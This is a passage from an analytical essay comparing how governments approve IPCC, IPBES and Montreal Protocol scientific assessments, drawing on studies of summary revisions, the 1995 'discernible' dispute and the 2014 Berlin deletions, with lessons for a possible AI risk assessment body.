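The IPCC uses three terms for what governments do to a text, and each commits governments to something very different. A short factsheet explains the terms (IPCC, 2024), and the IPCC's rules give the details.

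| | Approval | Adoption | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Summaries for policymakers | The longer part of a synthesis report, and overview chapters of reports on methods | Full chapters and technical summaries |
| How governments examine the text | Line by line | Section by section, in a synthesis report about a page or less at a time | As a whole, without discussing each line |
| What they can change | Any wording, figure or order, and they can add or delete material | They can identify passages that don't fit the summary or the underlying reports; authors rewrite them | Very little in practice, because of the length and technical detail |
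| What they cannot do | Make the summary inconsistent with the chapters | Treat the longer text as a second summary to negotiate line by line | Take over the content, which remains the authors' responsibility |

A synthesis report combines the findings of several volumes. Delegates provisionally approve its summary and then adopt the longer text, so that the two are consistent. For the three main volumes, a working group approves each summary. When the full IPCC accepts the summary, it can note substantial disagreements but can't change the wording.

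The full chapters carry a label stating that the working group has accepted them "but not approved in detail". During the session, the authors check the summary to ensure that it follows the chapters. After acceptance, they may change the chapters only to make minor editorial corrections or to match the approved summary, and they must list the changes made to match the summary in writing. The list matters because these changes make the chapters follow the summary.

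Governments review the IPCC's technical papers but do not approve them. These papers draw on material already in IPCC reports, and the climate convention's parties sometimes request them. Governments comment twice, and then the authors finish the paper in consultation with the Bureau. If government comments reveal a differing view that the paper does not adequately reflect, a footnote can state it. No delegation can hold up publication by withholding its agreement. This process would suit a short paper on an urgent AI risk better than an approval session would.

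### The dispute over a "discernible" human influence

The best-documented dispute over a single IPCC sentence took place in Madrid in November 1995 and concerned whether scientists could yet see a human influence in the climate record. Chapter 8 of the second assessment, led by the climate scientist Benjamin Santer, concluded that they probably could.

The sentence had already gone through several rounds of drafting and review. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes a July meeting at which Santer defended the chapter before about six dozen scientists. Roughly a dozen of them stayed after dinner and spent nearly three hours on the paragraph that would summarise the chapter. Two more drafts and rounds of review followed. Several governments, including the US, then pointed out that the beginning and end of Chapter 8 did not quite match.

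In Madrid, 177 delegates from 96 countries had three days to agree on the summary. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led the opposition, working closely with an energy industry lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition. Kenya's delegate proposed dropping the chapter altogether. The chair sent the objectors to a drafting group with about six authors, and the group worked for most of a day. The Kenyan, a trained scientist, came and listened. The Saudis did not come, but objected again when Santer presented the revised text. The Kenyan then told the meeting that he too belonged to a small delegation, had managed to attend the drafting group, and now had no objection to the chapter. Schneider, who sat next to him in the drafting group, believed this stopped a growing revolt by oil exporters and developing countries.

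Governments still had to agree on the sentence for the summary. John Houghton, the British meteorologist who co-chaired the session, later published the draft sentence and the alternatives. The magazine Down To Earth quoted another version, probably from an earlier draft, in *The conviction that humans are responsible for changes in the world's climate*. The final wording is a heading in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*.

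| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quoted by Down To Earth | "Taken together, these results point towards a detectable human influence on global climate" |
| Draft that Houghton gives | "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate" |
| Alternatives in the session | The balance, weight or preponderance of evidence; points to, suggests or indicates; an appreciable, detectable, measurable or discernible influence |
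| Approved heading | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" |

Saudi Arabia argued that even "balance of evidence" was too strong. The debate lasted well over an hour, until somebody proposed "discernible" in place of "appreciable" and the delegates applauded. Houghton credits the UK delegate with the proposal, while the historian Spencer Weart, in *Madrid 1995*, credits Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, who had heard the word from the UK delegate. "Discernible" suited both sides because it means only that the influence can be detected and leaves its size open.

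An objector can use the chapter against its authors, as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait did with a neighbouring sentence. The draft summary mentioned "more convincing evidence" from studies that compared observed patterns of warming with those predicted by models. The two countries wanted "some preliminary evidence", and they had a proper argument, since the draft of Chapter 8 had itself called such evidence preliminary. After an hour and a half, everyone else who had spoken still disagreed with them. The meeting settled on "more convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording the two countries' dissent, and they later asked the IPCC to withdraw the footnote. Santer remembers the episode differently, and told Chemnick that the Saudis gave in on the main finding when they faced a footnote showing them alone. Houghton's version seems more reliable on this point because he gives the wording of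 both sentences, but in both versions the Saudis did not want to be seen standing alone.

Witnesses also disagree about who won. Houghton recalled that the meeting had made "no unsatisfactory compromises" and that the result was clearer and more accurate than the draft. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author, gives a much angrier account in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*. He wrote that delegates spent hours seeking language that would satisfy two countries when 93 others agreed. The delegates ran out of time for the longer summary, which became a technical summary without their approval, and spent almost all of the last day on a shorter one. He claims that Houghton panicked in the final hours and accepted Saudi wording throughout.

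That goes too far for the main finding, the "discernible" sentence, which kept the phrase that Saudi Arabia had attacked. But Trenberth has a point about the headings, which lost some of their plain language. He had suggested one stating that particles from human pollution "tend to mask global warming", and most delegates liked it. The published heading reads "Anthropogenic aerosols tend to produce negative radiative forcings", which is true, but most ministers would not understand it.

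Government approval also meant that a delegate who disliked the finding could no longer dismiss it as the opinion of some scientists. In July 1996 Bolin told the parties to the climate convention that governments had agreed on the paragraph after extensive discussion, according to the IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2* (1996).

By then the dispute had moved to Chapter 8. Delegates in Madrid had asked for revisions to it, and Santer made them in early December. He also removed its concluding summary, because no other chapter had one. The full IPCC accepted the report later that month, but nobody had reviewed the chapter again after his changes. In a June 1996 Wall Street Journal article, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the chapter's authors of corrupting peer review.

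Edwards and Schneider reject the charge, though Schneider was not a neutral judge because he had helped revise the chapter in Madrid. Delegates had requested the changes, Houghton had authorised them, and no member government supported Seitz. But Edwards and Schneider concede that the rules of the time neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. The current rule, with its written list, closes most of that gap. Santer lost a summer of research to defending himself. Any assessment body that lets authors revise a report after governments have seen it should publish the changes at once, so that nobody else describes them first.

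### How IPBES does it

IPBES governments also approve the summary and accept the chapters. Their most recent approval session, held in Manchester in February 2026, considered an assessment of how businesses affect and depend on biodiversity. According to the research network GLP (2026), 79 experts had worked on the assessment for three years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 8 February 2026* (2026) reports that it was IPBES's first fast-track assessment.

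The approval itself was no faster than at the IPCC, so a fast track evidently shortens the scientists' work more than the governments'. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *At the interface of science and policy* (2026) reports that more than 150 delegations and over 1,000 people attended. Talks on the summary went so slowly on the morning of 4 February that the chairs added an evening session. The Biodiversity Consultancy's *The IPBES Assessment* (2026) reports that the talks ended at 11:59 p.m. on 7 February, after five days, and governments approved the text the next morning.

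At IPBES, a working group is a part of the plenary that meets during the session, whereas an IPCC working group is a standing body with its own field of science and a session for its own volume. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *IPBES 12 Highlights* (2026) reports that in Manchester one group negotiated the summary while another agreed work plans and discussed an external review of the organisation. This saves a separate meeting, but a one-person delegation has to choose between attending the discussion of the science and the discussion of how the organisation is run. The same plenary then approves the result, so no second body can note disagreements afterwards.

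The business summary was also unusual in setting out options for companies as well as governments, so delegates were negotiating advice to people who were not members of the body. Other IPBES disputes have been about basic vocabulary. De Pryck points to research by Hughes and Vadrot on the struggle over "biocultural diversity", a term that links the variety of living things to the variety of human cultures. Such a term can affect whose knowledge counts in later reports, so governments have reason to fight over it even when no number depends on it.

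### The IPCC reviews its own rules

In March 2026, IPCC members met in Bangkok and discussed whether to revise their procedures. A document from the meeting, IPCC (2026), collects proposals from 19 delegations on topics including choosing authors, conflicts of interest and the use of AI in preparing reports. The main disagreement about approval is over consensus.

The UK wants members to be able to vote on procedural questions when consensus fails. India and Saudi Arabia reject any alternative to consensus. India holds that without it there can be no approval and no report, while Saudi Arabia wants discussions to continue or wait until everyone agrees. Both positions are stricter than the early principle that allowed members to record differing views. If the IPCC wrote India's version into its rules, a lone objector's informal power would become a formal veto.

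Other proposals deal with delegates' exhaustion. Türkiye wants sessions to end on time because small delegations can't stay for extra days, and it would limit how long and how often delegations speak. Saudi Arabia proposes that a majority of developing countries be present for every decision, from the opening of a meeting to its close. Both proposals respond to a real problem, since Trenberth estimated that only about 30% of the nations were still in the room at the end in Madrid. But he also recalled the Saudi delegation claiming during those hours that the meeting lacked a quorum, when the rules required none. Under the Saudi proposal such a claim could succeed, and a delegation that wanted no text could block it by talking until enough others had left. Türkiye's limits would help small delegations without creating that incentive.

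Meeting online might be an easier way to include them. The IPCC approved the three main volumes of its sixth assessment that way during the pandemic, and each session took about two weeks. India and Saudi Arabia oppose making remote attendance normal. India argues that huddles don't work when some delegates join by video, and Saudi Arabia worries about poor connections in developing countries. India's objection deserves serious consideration because so much of the agreement in Madrid depended on who sat in a small room with the authors.

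Large changes to the IPCC's rules look unlikely. Sweden and Switzerland oppose any amendment to its basic principles and would consider only small changes to the detailed procedures. Members normally decide by consensus, so India or Saudi Arabia could also block a move to voting. In Bangkok, delegates could not at first agree even on how to conduct the review. A huddle did not resolve the timing, so they set up a contact group.

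## What government approval changes in the text

De Pryck reports two opposing opinions about government approval, and a comparison of the drafts with the approved texts shows that neither is accurate as a general description. In 2007 Houghton, who had co-chaired the session in Madrid, maintained that nobody altered the summaries "for political or ideological reasons". Some researchers who wrote the 2014 report on cutting emissions later complained that a summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers.

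Government approval can remove a passage, make it vaguer, add a qualification or make it clearer. Deletions and vaguer wording usually leave the reader less informed. A qualification may correct the text or evade the point, while clearer wording helps the reader. Judging approval requires knowing how often each change occurs and which findings it affects.

### Most passages grow

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft that governments received for written comment with the text they finally approved. It covers all eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, which the IPCC published in 2007 and in 2013–14. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

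They also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. In six of the eight, the ratio was 0.17 or less, so the text gained about six or more words for each one it lost. The exceptions were the 2007 summary on climate impacts (0.47) and the 2014 summary on cutting emissions (0.33), the only two that ended up with fewer figures. Both approval sessions were unusually tense. According to Hughes's *The Politics of Approval*, some participants called the 2007 session one of the worst meetings they had ever attended.

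Even politically sensitive passages usually grew. Mach and colleagues counted the words in nine of them from the fifth assessment:

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The "hiatus", an apparent slowdown in warming | Physical science | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions | Physical science | 145 | 275 | +90% |
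| Global economic losses | Impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on "dangerous" interference with the climate | Impacts | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Fundamental change in response to warming | Impacts | 163 | 153 | −6% |
| Approaches to cutting emissions, including ethics | Cutting emissions | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| International cooperation | Cutting emissions | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on "dangerous" interference with the climate | Synthesis report | 156 | 0 | Deleted |

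Longer text does not show that a finding became stronger, because the added words may explain or hedge it. Within the same year, governments approved a longer box on "dangerous" interference in one session and deleted a box on the same topic in another, so the topic alone did not decide the outcome. Mach and colleagues put much weight on how the chairs run a session. One of them, Christopher Field, co-chaired the session that kept the box, so this explanation reflects well on him, though it may well be right.

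For that session's summary, on impacts, they also classified all 886 revisions by purpose. The summary's authors had made 598 of these before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came from the session. Before the session, the most common purposes were clarity (20%), scientific rigour (18%) and explanation (12%). During the session, they were relevance to policy and fuller coverage of examples (15% each), followed by explanation (14%) and clarity (13%).

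These figures are more reliable on timing than on motive. Field, Mach and a third member of the team had edited the volume that the summary came from. Mach assigned the purposes of the changes herself, and the fourth member checked them. Insiders know why a sentence changed, but they have reasons to interpret the change favorably. For instance, if a delegate lobbied for an example from her own region, they could classify the revision as fuller coverage. The figures also come from a single summary, from a session that went fairly well.

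### The country groups of 2014

The session on cutting emissions went badly. It met in Berlin in April 2014 with 107 governments present, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Many of the same governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol had set emission limits for developed countries only, and large developing countries wanted to keep that division. The draft summary contained figures that grouped countries by region and by income. The income groups did not match the Kyoto division because they separated the faster-growing developing countries from the poorest.

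Governments had already shown in their written comments what they would fight over. Hughes prints a selection, sorted into the two camps by their content, since the IPCC removed most country names:

- A comment from the developed side called it "biased and factually incorrect" that developed countries bore much of the causal responsibility for climate change. Developing countries, it argued, had produced 48% of emissions between 1850 and 2010.
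- Another from that side wanted to delete a statement that emissions per person were "markedly higher" in developed countries, because one of the report's own figures showed several developing countries at similar levels.
- China objected that the draft concentrated on 2000 to 2010, a period whose trend depends heavily on the years chosen. It asked for historical emissions and emissions per person.
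- A comment from the developing side asked the authors to delete the remark that the Kyoto Protocol did not directly regulate developing countries' emissions, "which have grown rapidly over the past decade".

Both sides asked for deletions and could cite data. Emissions per year, per person and since 1850 are all legitimate measures, but each makes a different group of countries look responsible. Scientists can say which numbers are correct, but they will find it much harder to decide, on scientific grounds alone, which of them belongs in a thirty-page summary.

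A contact group worked on the problem for three days without solving it. Delegates then removed the figures, all the related paragraphs and even the references to the corresponding material in the full report. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach and colleagues count three, plus ten panels. Developing countries with growing economies and emissions had opposed the figures, saying they worried that policymakers would use the summary in the talks on the new agreement, even though the summary exists to be useful to negotiators.

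The section on international cooperation lost two thirds of its words in the same week, after a dispute that was partly about a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Robert Stavins, who had drafted the section, wrote that delegates in the closed groups "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". He complained to the Bureau in a letter, which he later published with the missing text.

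Other authors published the deleted figures in *Science*, and by July they were publicly debating what to learn from the episode, as Pidcock (2014) reported in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi wanted readers to pay more attention to the chapters and technical summaries, whose language governments had less chance to tone down. Victor later suggested handling the most controversial political questions outside the IPCC altogether. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha opposed insulating scientists from politics. They wanted authors and governments to decide together how to present such data, since any grouping of countries has political implications. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators. The comparison does not quite fit the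 Berlin meeting, where governments were disputing how the report itself should group countries.

John Broome's account of the synthesis report, approved later that year, gives a less happy picture of joint work. The authors saved the paragraph on climate justice by threatening to resign, although the evidence for it had not changed. In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, De Pryck (2021) used ethnographic methods, closely observing the participants as they produced the same summary, and found much arguing, a great deal of compromising and some bargaining. Arguing can improve a text because the better reason may win, but bargaining favours whoever is more willing to walk away.

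The 2014 summary became less complete on the point where governments disagreed most. The chapters kept the material missing from the summary, and in their published complaints the authors objected more to omissions than to errors in what remained. But a minister who read only the summary could not learn how emissions were divided among groups of countries, which was among the most useful things to know before Paris. An AI assessment under the same rules would probably run into trouble with a chart that sorted serious incidents by the developer's home country, even if the data were sound.

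### Vague words and honest qualifications

Changes of wording take more judgement to assess than deletions, which are easy to spot. At the 2022 session on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia asked at least seven times to add the word "unabated", meaning not captured before reaching the air, to sentences about reducing emissions. The word can be a fair qualification in a single sentence, since a power station that captures its carbon dioxide does less damage than one that doesn't. But repeating it throughout a summary shifts the emphasis from burning less fuel to capturing more carbon, and Hughes thinks it also makes the text less clear.

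The same summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to slow the spread of its message. Longer texts are harder to quote and easier to ignore. Mach and colleagues treat growth mostly as a sign of added explanation. That seems right for their summary on impacts, but growth clearly isn't always a benefit.

Governments also try to strengthen the text. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) explains that the summary of the 2023 synthesis report drew, often word for word, on earlier reports from the same cycle. Delegates still went through it line by line. Finland wanted a sentence naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the sentence was never added, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis,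 and Trinidad and Tobago often spoke up for the authors in the three main sessions of the sixth assessment. Comparing drafts would miss most of this, because it would not show sentences that governments blocked before they entered the text or sentences that an ally successfully defended.

Disputes about certainty are somewhat easier to judge, because the IPCC assigns probabilities to specific terms. "Very likely" means above 90%, and "likely" means above 66%. In 2007 the draft summary on physical science stated that greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely caused most of the recent warming. China and Saudi Arabia proposed dropping "very", or writing "increasingly very likely", but the published summary kept "very likely". Two months later, at the session on impacts, objections from the same two countries lowered the stated certainty of another finding, and a lead author reportedly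 walked out, though accounts of this differ.

Fixed probability terms help authors defend their findings during approval. If a delegate wants to remove "very" from "very likely", they can explain that this changes the stated probability and use the chapter to show what it should be. They can't do this when someone proposes "some" or "various", because those words have no defined values. Defining probability terms in advance would protect an AI assessment's findings in the same way, including against pressure to exaggerate them.

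Mach and colleagues recorded the purposes of changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. Only about 5% of these purposes were to adjust how far a statement was qualified, and most of those adjustments came from authors before the session. Added caution therefore seems to be a smaller part of approval than the famous disputes suggest, at least when a session goes well.

### Do the summaries become easier to read?

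In *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016) scored the readability of the 20 summaries published between 1990 and 2014 and of news articles about them. They used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier texts and falls as the average number of words per sentence or syllables per word rises. The summaries averaged 20 and tabloid articles 50, with articles in *Nature*, *Science* and the quality newspapers in between.

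They also compared the drafts of the eight summaries from 2007 and 2013–14 with the approved versions. Readability fell in five and rose in three. Based on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's accounts of the sessions, they found that all five declines came from tense meetings and all three improvements from cooperative ones. The score for the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, approved in Berlin, fell the most, by 5.3 points to 6.7, the lowest in the whole sample. Its draft must have scored about 12, which was already well below average.

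Mach and colleagues repeated the calculation after removing references to chapters and all text in figures and tables. Readers skip such references, so this is the better method. They found that four summaries had become easier to read and four harder. The two studies agree on the direction of change for five of the eight, but disagree on both physical science summaries and on the 2007 summary on cutting emissions. With Mach's results, the link between the mood of a meeting and the readability of its summary holds for only those five. The link may still exist, but eight cases are weak evidence.

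Flesch scores are also crude. "CO2" and "RF" count as short words, so a page full of abbreviations can score well. Mach and colleagues therefore used five further measures from a program called Coh-Metrix. Only one summary got worse at repeating and connecting its main words and ideas. Five improved in their use of linking words that explain how things relate, and five ended up with more concrete vocabulary. Only three ended up with simpler syntax, which is roughly what one would expect if delegates keep asking authors to explain themselves, because an explanation often makes a sentence longer.

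The IPCC's summaries were similar on several measures to those from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, which professional editors had worked on, but they were far more abstract. The exception was the 2014 summary on impacts, whose team had put unusual effort into editing the language. Having a good editor work on the text before the approval session would probably improve readability more than any change to the approval rules.

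### How much of the caution comes from scientists

Scientists can make a report's prose dense and careful as easily as governments can. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* describes their view that professional norms and the fear of seeming alarmist lead scientists to understate risks relative to the evidence. The climate scientist James Hansen complained of a similar "scientific reticence" in 2007, particularly about sea level. If they are right, the draft already contains a good deal of caution before governments review it.

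A lead author of the IPCC's health chapter suspects that repeated rounds of comment make authors avoid clear statements (*Defogging Climate Change Communication*). Both governments and outside experts take part in those rounds. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the terms for confidence and likelihood in the fifth assessment's work on physical science. They expected mostly terms from the extremes of the scale, since scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans affect the climate (*Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency*, ConservationBytes, 2019). They concluded that the IPCC undersells the danger. The count alone doesn't support that conclusion, because scientists can be nearly certain that people are warming the planet and still be unsure what will happen to rainfall in a particular region. An accurate report would therefore contain plenty of terms from the middle of the scale.

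Authors also anticipate governments' objections, which makes the two sources of caution hard to separate. Sometimes this leads them to defend a finding better. In 2013 the scientists writing one physical science chapter wanted the summary to include the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. They knew from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, so they worded their chapter to withstand objections. *Changing climate change*, a study of the concept's history, describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it in the session. Governments approved it after every other part of the summary, and the passage on cumulative emissions nearly doubled in length.

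*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026), the newest study, found that the IPCC summaries governments approve lean towards the more severe end of the technical evidence, while staying within the ranges the scientists gave. This complicates the charge that approval waters down the science. The study used large language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and their newspaper coverage. Some pairs compared a claim from the technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line, with its counterpart in the approved summary. The approved summaries were more severe mainly because they stressed the higher figures in a range, and less because they dropped statements of uncertainty.

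The effect is modest. The models rated each shift from −2 to +2, and Pielke reports that the average for an assessment was between 4% and 13% of the maximum. The 2007 peak is equivalent to moving about one claim in four by one step. The shift does not necessarily mean that anyone exaggerated, since a short document about risk will naturally give more room to large effects. It is also unclear from the ratings whether authors or governments caused the shift, because authors choose the findings for the summary before governments edit them.

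The study does not refute Brysse and colleagues, although Pielke, a long-time critic of the IPCC's use of extreme emission scenarios, thinks it does. It takes the technical summary as its starting point, so it cannot detect any caution that scientists had already built into that document or the research behind it. Scientists could understate a risk in the technical summary, and the short summary could then restore part of the emphasis. But the results are evidence against the simpler story in which authors write a bold text and governments steadily tone it down.

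Together, these studies suggest that much of the general caution and most of the difficult prose come from scientists, while governments mainly cause gaps on a few subjects that affect their interests. The claim about scientists is less certain, because nobody has measured how they would write if governments had no say.

### The case for approval

Defenders of approval can reply that what happened in Berlin was an exception and that approval usually improves the text. Field told Inside Climate News, in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that approval is "a little jewel", because scientists can't "road test their approach to explaining things" anywhere else. Delegates are the summary's intended readers, and most of the discussion in a session is about what the draft's terms mean. A sentence that confuses an official who has studied the draft for weeks will also confuse a minister.

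Governments also catch mistakes. Many of their reviewers have spent years in the climate negotiations, and Hughes notes that they quickly spot passages where authors have misunderstood or misdescribed the talks. The developed country that checked a sentence about emissions per person against the report's own figure had a stake in the result, but the check was also good reviewing. De Pryck, who is attentive to the politics of approval, still finds that most government comments make the summary clearer and that some give abstract statements a needed "reality check".

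The third argument is that approval barely changes the full report. Evidence that governments cut from the summary stays in the chapters, where anyone can read it.

This is a good case for letting governments question the authors closely, but a weaker one for letting them block a sentence. Two thirds of the revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts came from written comments, which authors can also invite on an expert-owned report. They could even go through the draft with delegates in a meeting, then decide for themselves what to change. Authors might listen less carefully if nobody could block the text. Mach and colleagues find signs that authors respond more fully, especially on relevance to policy, in the session, where they need everyone's agreement. So the power to block probably makes authors somewhat more attentive, but it also leaves an occasional gap like the one of 2014.

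Few delegates read the chapters, so the safeguard mainly helps researchers, journalists and well-staffed delegations. A delegate from a small country is much less likely to find the missing figure, particularly once the summary no longer refers to it.

### The missing comparison

No summary exists in two versions, one written for government approval and one written without it. The draft that governments receive is a poor substitute for the second, because its authors knew governments would review it. Comparing that draft with the approved text would miss any self-censorship, as well as any clarity gained because authors expected questions. The technical summary is a closer substitute, but it is longer and meant for more specialised readers, so it would differ from the approved summary in some ways even without government approval.

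The existing studies can show what changed between two texts and roughly when. They show that the text usually grows, that deep cuts are uncommon, and that some of the worst cuts were to comparisons between countries. They cannot show whether approval makes a summary more accurate overall, because word counts, readability scores and lists of purposes drawn up by people who ran the process don't measure accuracy.

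A better test would be fairly easy to run. Independent experts could read passages from the draft and from the approved summary, without knowing which was which, and judge each against the chapter for accuracy and omissions. The draft would already have been written for approval, but the experts could still tell whether the final week had improved it. Any AI assessment body that adopts approval should publish the authors' last draft beside the approved summary, so that outsiders can run this test and delegates know to expect it.

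## How the ozone panels answer questions from treaty parties

Parties to the Montreal Protocol negotiate over what to ask the experts and later over how to respond, but the experts alone write the answer, whereas IPCC delegates negotiate over the scientists' text.

This arrangement dates from the original treaty. Article 6, which the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* reprints for new delegates, requires the parties to assess their controls on ozone-depleting substances at least every four years, beginning in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they study. The panels then have a year to report. Legally, the parties carry out the assessment, using information from the experts. The governments that commission a report can also tighten the treaty in response, whereas the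 IPCC's member governments have to take its findings to a separate negotiation.

### Three panels, and who signs their summaries

The science panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and draws on hundreds of atmospheric scientists. The environmental effects panel studies how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or technology panel, examines substitutes for the controlled substances and the remaining demand for them. It has about 20 members and five committees of about the same size, on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration.

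Each four-year assessment begins when the parties adopt a decision listing its topics. They named eight for the 2022 science report. One was how the emissions implied by countries' reports compared with those scientists inferred from measurements of the air. Another, which became a new chapter, was how cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight would affect ozone. The panel's co-chairs and a steering committee then planned the chapters, asked scientists and policymakers to comment on the outline, and recruited the authors. About 230 scientists from 30 countries took part, and reviewers made more than 3,500 comments on the first drafts.

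The science panel's executive summary is also approved line by line, but by scientists. According to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), published by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, 74 people met in Geneva for five days in July 2022 to revise and approve the summary. They were steering committee members, authors, review editors, reviewers and a few invited experts. No government delegation had a say, although some of the scientists worked for governments. Two of the four co-chairs of the 2026 assessment, for instance, work for US agencies.

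The scientists met again in July 2026 to complete the next summary, and NOAA's full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* is due at the end of the year. The 2026 summary runs to 55 pages, about as long as the IPCC's 2022 summary on cutting emissions after governments expanded it, so scientists can evidently produce a long summary without diplomats. The 2022 ozone panel put a much shorter list of highlights at the front, which its members drafted during the Geneva meeting.

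After the four-year reports, the co-chairs of all three panels write a joint synthesis for the parties. Governments originally planned to do this themselves. Under the science panel's first terms, kept on record by the Ozone Secretariat, a working group of the parties would have consolidated the reports and prepared recommendations. The experts now control the document that a busy delegate is most likely to read.

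### Asking for something extra

At any annual meeting, the parties can adopt a decision asking a panel to report on a particular issue by a set date, without waiting for the next four-yearly assessment. The technology panel can give the job to one of its committees or set up a temporary task force that includes outside experts and normally lasts no more than a year. The technology panel also reports every year on technical progress.

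Some requests need no new decision. A party can notify the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, if it believes that an uncontrolled chemical could damage the ozone layer and that firms may soon produce a lot of it. The science panel then estimates the chemical's effect on ozone, the technology panel examines its uses and possible alternatives, and both report to the next annual meeting. The panels may also report any development they consider important, even if no government asked about it.

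Governments negotiate the wording of their requests because it affects how they can use the answers. Every three years, the technology panel estimates how much money the treaty's fund needs to help developing countries comply. In July 2026, after receiving the first estimate for 2027–2029, delegates spent the last day of a meeting in Bangkok negotiating what the panel should consider in a supplementary report, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 17 July 2026* (2026). In November, after talks that ran past midnight, they agreed on $695 million for the fund, including $335 million carried over, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

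Requests are still political, and a government could word one narrowly to get a convenient number. But requests are public, unlike authors' self-censorship, so other governments can see what a request leaves out and ask for more.

Experts also attend the meetings where governments draft their decisions. At a 2025 working group meeting, members of the technology panel supported delegates who were negotiating draft texts, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The delegates write their own text and can ask the experts whether it makes technical sense.

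### One request, from a strawberry nursery to a treaty decision

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, and it also destroys ozone. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it for most purposes by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, but a country may ask for an exemption for a "critical" use. Canada's request for 2025 shows the procedure:

1. **Nomination.** Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Such requests are due by 24 January of the year before the intended use. The country must show that doing without the gas would significantly disrupt the market and that users have no technically and economically feasible substitute.
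2. **First evaluation.** The technology panel's methyl bromide committee checked the request against those criteria. It can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information. In May 2024 it provisionally recommended all 2.85 tonnes.
3. **Discussion and final report.** Delegates consider the provisional figure at a working group meeting in the summer, and the nominating country can respond. The committee then makes its final recommendation, which in this case appeared in August.
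4. **Decision.** At their annual meeting that autumn, the parties permitted 2.85 tonnes, less any stocks that Canada already had. They asked Canada to report back on how it had carried out the decision.

The final decision therefore matched the provisional recommendation. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which records the outcome, all parties "should strive to respect" the committee's results. That wording leaves them free to depart from a recommendation. National regulators then carry out the parties' decision, as the US did for 2006 through the EPA's rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2006).

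In most earlier years, countries received less than they asked for. The figures below, from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), cover all countries that applied.

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes exempted | Share exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 86% |
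| 2016 | 809 | 658 | 81% |
| 2020 | 111 | 82.9 | 75% |
| 2024 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 100% |

These figures compare requests with decisions, so they don't show how much of each cut came from the committee and how much from the parties. The committee has recommended less than a country wanted when there were feasible alternatives, or when the country failed to show that there were none. The fall in requests is more striking than the cuts. Countries submitted over 140 nominations for 2005, totaling 18,700 tonnes. Canada submitted the only nomination for 2025 and promised not to apply for 2026.

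The fall doesn't prove that every farmer switched to a substitute, because some may have used up old stocks. Only countries that apply for an exemption have to report their stocks, and the committee thinks that unreported stocks may total about 1,000 tonnes, about 350 times Canada's last request. It has repeatedly suggested that all countries report them. The parties had also exempted methyl bromide used to treat goods for quarantine and before shipment. The science panel estimates that ending those emissions would bring ozone-destroying chemicals in the stratosphere back to their 1980 level two years sooner. The experts could therefore give a precise answer about one nursery and point out that much larger amounts of the gas lay outside the question, but only the parties could change the rules.

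The procedure also shows how a panel can make recommendations without making policy. Under the technology panel's terms of reference, it "does not recommend policy", yet it recommends how many tonnes of a chemical a country should get. It can do this because the parties decided in advance what makes a use critical. The experts still need judgement, particularly about whether a substitute is economically feasible, but they apply the parties' standard instead of having to invent their own.

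### How new findings tightened the treaty

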